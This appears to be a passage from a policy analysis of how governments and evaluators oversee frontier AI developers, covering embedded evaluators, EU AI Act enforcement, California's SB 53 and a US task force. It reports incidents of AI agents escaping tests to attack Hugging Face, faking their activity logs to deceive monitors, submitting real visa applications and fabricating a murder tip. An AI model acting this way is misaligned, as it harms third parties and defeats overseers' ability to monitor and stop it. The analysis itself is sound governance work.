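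Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves the members of such units individually, they can contact the agency directly, and interfering with their work can lead to fines. But in 2024 an expert panel that Congress had asked for found that Boeing's reorganised unit still left room for retaliation, particularly through pay and furlough decisions, which remained with the company.

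Paying evaluators a public salary doesn't fully protect their work from company pressure either. The House committee found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected, much as the NRC gave way at Davis-Besse.

### What separates the inspector from the employee

| | NRC resident inspector | Boeing employee acting for the FAA, before 2020 | METR's team at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
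|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The regulator | Boeing | METR | Outside organisations; OpenAI approves Transluce's staff |
| Pay | Federal salary | Boeing salary | None from Anthropic | None for Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Length of posting | Up to seven years | No fixed limit | "Ongoing", in Amodei's promise | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Direct line to an authority | Yes, to an agency that can halt the plant | Mostly through Boeing's managers | No such line reported | For Transluce, the charity's committee, which can block releases |
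| Freedom to publish | The NRC publishes her inspection reports | None | Yes, apart from narrow redactions | Transluce can publish on released models, with redactions |
| Protection from removal | The plant can't remove her | Little | None reported | OpenAI controls staff approval and further access |

In the first two rows of the table, METR's team is much closer to the inspector than to the Boeing employee. Nobody at Anthropic can cut a METR researcher's bonus, for example. The team may also be freer to publish than an inspector, who needs her agency to issue the report.

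The last row would be more worrying if METR could not publish. Dismissing a critical evaluator would embarrass the company, because METR could report the dismissal publicly.

But a company in serious trouble might accept the embarrassment. A contract could guard against that by setting a minimum term and requiring both sides to publish their reasons if it ends early.

The harder problem is that outside evaluators have no agency to call that has power over the company. An inspector who can't reach her control room's managers at 3 a.m. can call an agency that can give them orders. If METR's team found agents breaking out of a test at that hour, it could tell Anthropic's staff and later publish a report, but Anthropic would still decide whether to halt the test.

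An evaluator can trigger a pause without having the power to order one. The paper *Coordinated Pausing* describes schemes in which a failed test sets off a pause. In one version, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who have all agreed to pause if any model fails. In another, the law requires the tests and the pause. In both versions, the evaluator only has to report the result. Such schemes suit dangerous abilities that a test can measure, but are less useful for something unforeseen, such as a message board.

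Amodei has moved towards the public model. The Decoder reports that he has called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, as the FAA can with aircraft. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) listed embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. An evaluator with statutory access who could call such an agency would be in much the same position as a resident inspector.

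### Trade secrets and security

The companies' main objection to wide access is that evaluators might carry secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from simultaneously working at another. The concern is legitimate, because details of how a company trains its models can be very valuable and every additional person with access is another target for spies.

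But the information companies keep secret is often the evidence evaluators need. For example, an evaluator who can't study a model's training would struggle to discover that it had rewarded the model for getting around limits, as OpenAI's training did. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that METR has argued evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions.

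Having employees observe the evaluators would also cause problems. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as much as developers do, and that without it their independence and results are hard to trust. A developer that watches every test can work out what the evaluator suspects, and an engineer is unlikely to criticise her manager to an evaluator while a colleague takes notes.

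Some ways of protecting secrets have fewer drawbacks. METR's team works on Anthropic's hardware, and Clubic reports that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work. OpenAI's programme includes disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Governments rely heavily on punishment. A federal inspector who leaks a company's trade secrets can lose her job and go to prison, and that threat lets the NRC give her wide access. A law that set similar penalties for AI evaluators could allow them wide access too.

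### Auditors created by law

State legislators have worked on a different kind of outside evaluation, the independent audit. Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic backed, provides for yearly audits of large frontier developers. Because the state requires these audits, a developer can't cancel them after a bad year, as it could a voluntary pilot.

Two Californian bills deal with who the auditors are. AB 1405, as the state assembly passed it in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish a list of them and take reports of misconduct. The bill would not itself require developers to hire an auditor. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that obtained it would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm their models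 caused.

The original SB 813 resembles the Boeing arrangement in that the state would rely on work done by private people, though the certifiers would at least not be the developer's employees. But if developers can choose among several certifiers, a strict one may lose customers to a lenient one, and the attorney general would have to notice and withdraw the lenient one's approval.

A yearly audit can do a lot to prepare a company for an emergency. The auditor can check that somebody is on call at weekends, that the company has practised halting its agents, and that its tool for stopping them reaches every copy. She can ask why hacking tests ran without the monitors that covered other work. A company that expects these questions will probably keep better records, which help investigators later.

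An auditor who makes one short visit a year is very unlikely to be there when an emergency happens. About six weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board at OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face. If the visit is timed independently of events, the chance that it falls in those six weeks is 6/52, or about 12%. Even then, the auditor would have to look at the right server. The attack lasted a weekend, and an auditor whose report is due in the spring has no part in deciding whether to stop it.

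## The European AI Office and California's emergency office: legal duties to report and legal power to act

METR's team at Anthropic has no public agency to call that can give the company orders. The European Union and California have each gone part of the way towards creating one. The European AI Office, a department of the European Commission, receives reports of serious incidents from frontier developers, and the Commission can have a model taken off the European market. California's Office of Emergency Services has been responsible for receiving the state's AI incident reports since January 2026. It can read them and pass them on, but it can't order a developer to stop anything.

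Both laws fix the most obvious fault in the Australian case, because a developer now knows where to send a warning. The laws differ in what the recipient can do with that warning.

### One danger on its way through the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the law firm Orrick (2024), only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through the AI Office, while national authorities enforce most of the Act's other rules.

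Suppose a Belgian hospital group uses an agent built on such a model. On a Friday evening, the developer's staff notice that the agent is taking over accounts at other hospitals. Article 55 requires the developer to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines for these reports. Signing is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

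| What the model has contributed to | First report due after the developer learns of its model's part |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. For the hospital accounts, the first report would be due on Wednesday. If the agent had already wrecked the hospitals' systems, that report would be due on Sunday.

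After the report, the decisions pass to public bodies.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A qualified alert (Article 90) | A majority of the scientific panel | None |
| A request for information (Article 91) | The Commission | The Commission sets one in each request |
| An evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The AI Office, after consulting a board of member states | None |
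| Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The Commission | None |

A request for information must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk directly, for example after an alert from the panel.

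As its last and strongest step, the European Commission may request under Article 93 of the EU AI Act that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, that is up to $600 million.

### Sixty experts and an alarm bell

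The scientific panel is the part of this system most like an appointed representative. Its members come from outside the European Commission and can raise an alarm without being asked by the AI Office. The Commission has recruited 60 of them, including the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

The Commission selects the panel's members through an open call, for renewable two-year terms. The Act requires them to have current technical expertise and to be independent of every company that provides AI systems or models. They must declare their interests publicly and may not take instructions from anyone. They are therefore more independent of the developers than of the Commission, which chose them and can decline to renew their terms. That seems appropriate for a panel that watches AI companies, though it makes the panel a weaker check on a Commission that would prefer not to act.

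According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel can issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or if a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground matters if a developer has escaped the stricter rules. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* adds that a simple majority of the members must agree, which means 31 people on a full panel.

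Requiring 31 of the 60 experts to agree sets a high threshold for an alarm. This guards against false alarms, which matters because an official alert could badly damage a company's reputation and share price, and a single member with a grudge or a bad theory shouldn't be able to cause that. But the experts have other jobs, and a member who became worried on Friday evening would have to write down her reasons and get 30 colleagues to agree, which would probably take at least a few days.

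The panel's members may also lack evidence. They can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but the Commission decides whether to do so. An expert in Paris who suspects that a model misbehaves in internal tests has far less evidence than a METR researcher working inside Anthropic. The panel is better placed to notice slower dangers, such as a published method that removes a model's safeguards.

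Once the alert arrives, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter after informing the board of member states, but it has no duty to reach a decision. The panel can therefore give a formal warning with reasons and evidence and still have no right to an answer by any particular date. By contrast, a Swedish safety representative whose employer ignores her request can require the authority to consider it.

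### Could it work within hours?

The Commission can act faster than the table suggests, because the Act does not require it to take the steps in order. It can request information without an alert, and the "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests a measure is optional. Article 93 permits mitigation measures only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but it sets no such condition for restricting or withdrawing a model. The developer has a right to be heard, normally with at least ten working days to respond, but the rules allow the Commission to skip this when the matter is too urgent. So restricting a model within a weekend would probably be lawful.

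An emergency restriction by the AI Office would still be surprising. In the hospital case, the developer could wait until Wednesday to report and still meet the deadline. Somebody at the AI Office would then have to read the report, establish what the agent was doing and persuade someone with the power to sign a restriction. The Commission has 27 commissioners. The Act entrusts the work to the AI Office but doesn't name an official who may restrict a model at night or require the office to keep one on duty. Whoever signed would be withdrawing a product that thousands of European businesses might be using, based on a short notice from a company that was still investigating.

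A fine would also be slow, because the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing one. A developer that kept its model running over the weekend would pay many months later, if at all. Most large companies would presumably obey a formal request anyway.

A more basic limit is that a restriction under Article 93 covers only a model's availability on the market. This would work against an agent that hospitals have bought, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test inside OpenAI, and withdrawing OpenAI's products from Europe would not have stopped them. An order to mitigate the risk might cover internal work, but it has to follow an evaluation, which could easily take weeks. The Commission can therefore act quickly only against released models, although the danger in 2026 came mainly from models in testing.

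OpenAI did not recognise the Hugging Face attackers as its own agents until 20 July. Even on generous assumptions, a report under the five-day deadline would have been due on 25 July, twelve days after the attack ended.

### The AI Office's first four months

Frontier developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the office.

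Some of the requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on what developers tell it.

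On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for digital technology, convened the scientific panel to discuss the summer's attacks. The AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks that month, on the experts' advice according to Punto Informatico. The panel can give such advice more easily than a qualified alert because it needs no majority vote, and here the advice seems to have been enough to make the office act.

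Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By that account, it had not restricted or withdrawn any model almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

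Five months isn't necessarily slow for an investigation that could end in a fine of hundreds of millions of euros, but it does show that the office is doing investigative work rather than emergency response. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked, among other things, how many incidents there had been and which had affected European organisations. Officials would probably not have needed to ask if the companies had already reported such incidents fully.

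The companies may have had an argument for not reporting. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers doubt the Act covers these incidents. A Commission official told the press that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

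Article 55 gives the official's reading some support, since it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. It would also be strange if a model became exempt from safety rules because it was too dangerous to sell. But the exemption is worded broadly, and on the official's reading a developer learns whether the law applied to its test only after the test has gone wrong. A court may well have to settle this, and until it does, a developer's lawyers can give respectable reasons for not reporting.

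Limited staff and money also constrain the AI Office. The Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, and its start-up funding was about €46.5 million. Many of the staff work on research funding, robotics and promoting European AI, so only some could judge whether a developer's explanation in an incident report makes sense. Politics may matter as much. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms, and a commissioner asked to approve the withdrawal of an American model would take that into account.

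### What California wants to hear about

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive of AI legislation, lists the events that count as a "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
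- a catastrophic risk comes true (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage);
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer must report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to notify whichever authority is "appropriate", such as a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction.

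SB 53 oddly requires developers to send less urgent reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but lets them decide whom to contact in a life-threatening emergency. The office already runs a warning centre staffed day and night, which is more than the AI Act requires of the European AI Office. Letting developers choose has a purpose, since local police may be able to act sooner than a state office in Sacramento. But OpenAI also had to choose a recipient in September, and it chose a public inbox. The law could have required developers to call the warning centre as well.

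The threshold is a larger problem, because three of the four kinds of incident require somebody to have been hurt or something very expensive to have happened. The agent that cancelled a hospital's insulin order at 1 a.m. would probably not have caused a critical safety incident until a patient missed a dose, so the 24-hour deadline would not have started until then.

### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable

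On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office added that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the provision on deception could have applied. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its conditions in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, though this was hard to establish from what was then public. The test was designed to provoke hacking, but not an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition, showing a higher risk of mass death, was the hardest to meet because the attack caused no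 injuries and little financial damage.

The first condition looks easier to meet now. The investigators' report of 26 August, which came more than two weeks after Snow spoke, described agents faking parts of their own activity logs, a very clear case of deceiving a monitor. The last condition may still exclude the attack, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about that.

Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer has to know a great deal about an incident before it can tell whether the law requires a report, even though reports are meant to uncover that information. They want developers to report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risk, such as an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard. The agents' message board of late May would have been a good candidate for such a report.

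Such a rule would produce many more reports, most of them routine, and a small office could miss an important one. Arnold and Llerena want reports to be more detailed than they are now, but to ease the burden they would let developers report periodically or on relaxed timelines and require speed only for the most severe incidents. If a rapid report would interfere with the response, a developer could send a simple notice first and a thorough report later, much as states can under the nuclear convention.

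### What the office does with a report

A report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the online portal for submitting both, which members of the public can also use.

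California's emergency office must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review reports from the public. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI knew it was the attacker. But Hugging Face would have counted as a member of the public, so the office would have had no duty to read its report.

California's emergency office may also forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. The list does not include companies in danger. If a developer reported that its agents had found a way into a common type of server, the law would not expressly permit the office to show the report to the people who run such servers. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies. This seems the easiest improvement to make, since a warning can help even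 when the office has no power over the developer.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Some secrecy is sensible because a report may describe an unrepaired flaw, but the exemption also prevents outsiders from telling whether the reporting system works. The office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 1 January 2027, and none was available in 2026. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

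Developers that break the law face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which the attorney general enforces, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A company with $20 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face.

SB 53 makes the developer responsible for the response. Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages the risk that models used internally will get around its oversight. The state can punish a developer for violating its framework, but doesn't write or approve the framework.

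### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois law both use California's definition of a critical safety incident, so Arnold and Llerena's doubts about the Hugging Face attack apply in all three states. New York's main improvement is a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. The reports will go to a new office inside the state's financial regulator.

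| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 2 to 15 days, under the code of practice | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Can the recipient demand more information? | Yes | SB 53 gives the office no such power | Its main task is to assess developers |
| Can it restrict a model? | Yes, on the EU market | No | No |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

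If these deadlines had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, counting from 20 July, reports would have been due to New York by 23 July, the AI Office by 25 July and California by 4 August. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July, before all three dates.

### Reporting and response

The objection to all these laws is that reporting a danger does not stop it. Arnold and Llerena argue that if reports sit in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit. Naming a recipient supplies information, but none of the other missing parts of the role described in the first section. Reporting could even make things worse, because a developer that has filed its report may feel it has done its duty, while the official who receives it assumes that the developer is handling the problem.

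Defenders can reply that it is unfair to criticise SB 53 for failing to stop an attack, because it had a different purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, presents the law mainly as a way to gather evidence, because governments that regulate too early may entrench bad rules and those that wait may leave people exposed. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

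Legislators could learn from incident reports which dangers are common, and better rules might then prevent more harm than any order given during an emergency. But the legislature's findings in SB 53 also state that timely reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". California's emergency office can monitor and assess to some extent. To respond, it can pass on the report and use whatever general emergency powers the state has, but the Act itself gives it no power to issue orders.

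The European case shows that legal power alone is not enough. The Commission can restrict a model, which puts the EU well ahead of California in legal power, but no one is obliged to decide. Articles 90 to 93 use "may" for every important power, so each body can reasonably wait for another to go first, much as in the volunteer's dilemma. The panel may hope that the AI Office is already looking into the matter, and the office may take the panel's silence to mean that the experts aren't worried.

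A modest remedy would be to require a decision on each urgent report. A named official, or her deputy, would have to record within, say, twelve hours whether she was seeking a halt, passing the matter to another authority or leaving it with the developer, and why. She would often leave it with the developer, and often rightly, because the developer knows its systems better, but others could later question her about the recorded choice. The rule would be useless without staff who could question a developer's engineers at the weekend, and it could make officials too cautious if every wrong guess led to a public reprimand.

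California may soon go further. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including wider reporting of losses of control and a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that two years earlier he vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a similar "kill switch". OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047, but after the attack on Hugging Face it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

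The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include more incident reporting, compulsory independent oversight and authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom had already signed the two auditing bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, but the legislature has yet to take up the recommendations. The announcement also doesn't specify which state official would have the power to order a shutdown.

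If the legislature fills in the details, California could have a more useful stop power than the EU, at least for the kind of danger seen in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a state order could cover their internal tests as well as their products. The power would also be dangerous if the officials holding it couldn't judge the evidence. They might shut down a widely used model needlessly, which could leave hospitals and businesses without a service they depend on, or they might act too late to prevent harm.

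An order also works only if the company can carry it out. In July, OpenAI took ten days to shut down every known copy of the main model behind the attack. The recommendations would require developers to prepare shutdown protocols and have them verified in advance. This may prove the most valuable recommendation, because the developer's duty engineer could use the protocol hours before officials in Sacramento had read the report.

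## The US Super Intelligence Force: a named coordinator without new legal powers

The shutdown power that California's agencies recommended in November would belong to the state. President Donald Trump has ruled out new federal regulation of AI and instead asked four senior officials to coordinate what the government already does. He announced their group, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, using the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that his post did not indicate what authority the group would have.

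### Four officials and 120 days

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group held its first formal meeting on 15 October, adopted a charter and set up three committees, one under each vice chair, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that the group discussed no new laws or rules.

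The charter gives the group 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group should also examine whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards.

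The 120 days end on 12 February 2027 if counted from the first meeting. According to CNA, the White House said the leaders had established the group itself for 120 days, so there may be no coordinator after that date. Trump could easily extend the group's term, but any reporting procedure the group designs will need a permanent office to run it.

| Leader | Job in the Force | What he can order through his own office |
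|---|---|---|
| Clayton, national intelligence | Chair; also leads work on the White House accord | The priorities of the intelligence agencies |
| Ferguson, FTC | Law enforcement and responsibility | With his commission's backing, demands for company records and lawsuits over unfair or deceptive practices |
| Michael, Pentagon | Incident reporting and response | Military research and technology programmes |
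| Kupor, personnel office | Critical infrastructure | Hiring and personnel rules for federal civil servants |

Only Ferguson's office, the FTC, has general legal power over AI companies. It can ask a federal judge to stop a practice temporarily while a case proceeds, and judges sometimes grant such orders within a day or two. This is the closest any of the four comes to a stop power. But the FTC has to show that the company is probably breaking the law, for instance through a practice likely to cause consumers substantial injury. It might be able to show this for an agent that was cancelling hospital orders, but would have had much more trouble doing so for a message board inside OpenAI.

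The group as a whole has no reported power to give orders to companies. A president can tell agencies how to use their existing powers, but he generally needs a law that authorizes him to place a new duty on a private company.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who is not one of the four, took the most forceful federal action against an AI model in 2026. On 12 June he ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its Mythos and Fable models to every foreign country and foreign national, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Officials feared that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. Anthropic took both offline for all users the same day. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had never used this power before, and that specialists doubted whether export law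 covers models that customers use remotely. The US government can therefore get a model withdrawn within a day, even on uncertain legal ground. It might not do so for an agent that had escaped from a test, since export law has a different purpose.

### Twenty visa applications

The Force's first case arose before it had a charter. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 applications for temporary American visas, one in May and 19 in August. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it there. The applications were incomplete and nobody processed them. The department said its systems were never compromised.

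Anthropic found most of these cases in a review of test records that it began in July. The review first covered hacking tests, in which the model is not supposed to reach the internet. According to the company's report, quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), Anthropic then extended the review to tests that deliberately give the model internet access, and to less serious behaviour. Anthropic deserves credit for this, because a search confined to hacking would probably have missed the visa forms. Still, the State Department heard of the first application only about five months after it was filed.

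The same report gives more exact dates for another incident. On 18 July a Claude model came across a website asking for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, made up a sighting near the crime scene and submitted it. A spam filter caught the tip before any detective read it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police complained about the 81-day delay. As in Australia, most of the delay, 72 days in this case, came before the company knew about the incident, so a duty to report immediately could have removed only the last nine days.

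The Force told Anthropic to help the organisations affected, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. These demands were reasonable, but making them didn't test the Force much, because the model had already stopped, the damage was slight, and Anthropic had gone to the government before the Force issued its public demand. A harder case would involve an agent that was still running, or a company that wanted to keep quiet.

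### "Not optional"

The next day, 9 October, the four leaders published a statement saying that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the damage. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote, calling it a national security obligation. They also expected companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*.

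Some news organisations took this to mean that reporting was now compulsory. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) followed the leaders' wording closely, but also reported Axios's observation that they had specified no penalties or means of enforcement. The published accounts do not mention any law that created the obligation.

The administration's later conduct suggests that no such law existed. The charter adopted six days afterwards leaves open whether companies should have a legal duty to notify. On 17 October Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why the group was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). The group would hardly need to consider this if companies already had to report.

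The closest federal statute, a 2022 law, requires companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents in which they are the victims. In February 2026 the cybersecurity agency CISA was still collecting comments on the rule implementing it, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). When the rule takes effect, a hospital may have to report that an AI agent broke in, but the agent's developer would not have to report the same event merely because the agent was its own. The executive order Trump signed on 2 June also limits his agencies by prohibiting mandatory licensing of AI models, as Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes.

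Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The FTC can do so indirectly, by suing a company for deceiving its customers if the company publicly promises to report incidents at once and then hides one. This gives voluntary promises some legal weight, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

The demand may well work without a penalty. AI companies want government contracts, export permission and visas for their engineers, and few would choose to anger all the officials who control them. But a company that wants to comply also needs to know how soon to report and to whom. The demand calls for reports "immediately" but sets no deadline in hours, and the visa case went first to the department whose website the model had used. The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October include voluntary channels for reporting to those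 three agencies. Michael is responsible for designing a single system for early warnings. He described progress on it at a meeting on 12 November, but as of early December the White House does not seem to have announced a finished procedure. Until it does, companies have several plausible places to report and no obvious choice among them.

### The accord and its committees

The Force is also supposed to make sure companies keep their promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed this one-page agreement on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Several people at the same meeting, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs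 met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Each company agreed to four layers of checks. Internal controls should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they enter computer systems they were not meant to. An internal team checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards. A committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal team and the outside assessor.

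Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It leaves open the possibility of its measures becoming law later. For two months it had no dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the six companies (with SpaceX, xAI's owner, in xAI's place) agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December.

| Date | What the companies should have done |
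|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team and hired an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced how they will put the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The White House said the companies "committed" to the standards, but used weaker language about the committee meeting, for which they "will aim". Four weeks is also very little time to hire an auditor who could examine a frontier model properly. A company could meet the December date by signing a contract and leaving the audit itself until later.

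The accord asks companies to designate a committee of their own directors, and the White House referred in December to "an independent committee of its board". There should therefore be six committees, one at each company. Each board chooses its own, and no published account describes a government role in the choice. Some accounts, however, give the impression that a single committee will supervise the whole industry. iDNES.cz (2026), a Czech news site, wrote of "the independent committee" that would meet by the end of January. The confusion is understandable, because Trump had also said in September that he was considering a committee of about ten people to oversee AI.

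The independence of these committees will depend on who elects the directors. Zuckerberg, who signed the accord, controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace the directors who will judge whether the company has kept it. Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee, and the company's trust has the right to elect most of the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the charity, so it is unclear whether it would count as the committee the accord calls for or whether OpenAI will need a second one.

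The committees could still be useful, because a director who has received an auditor's report of a gap in monitoring can't easily claim later that nobody told her about it. But under the accord, the committees' role is to oversee and receive reports, and accounts of the accord mention no power to halt a model. Each board would have to grant that power separately.

### Legal relief for companies that report

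In October the Force threatened companies that reported late, but in November it turned to incentives. Officials at the meeting on 12 November urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension, so that companies would share what they knew. This account comes from *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, a summary of a Bloomberg report in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. Bloomberg's source was an official who asked not to be named because the meeting was closed to the public.

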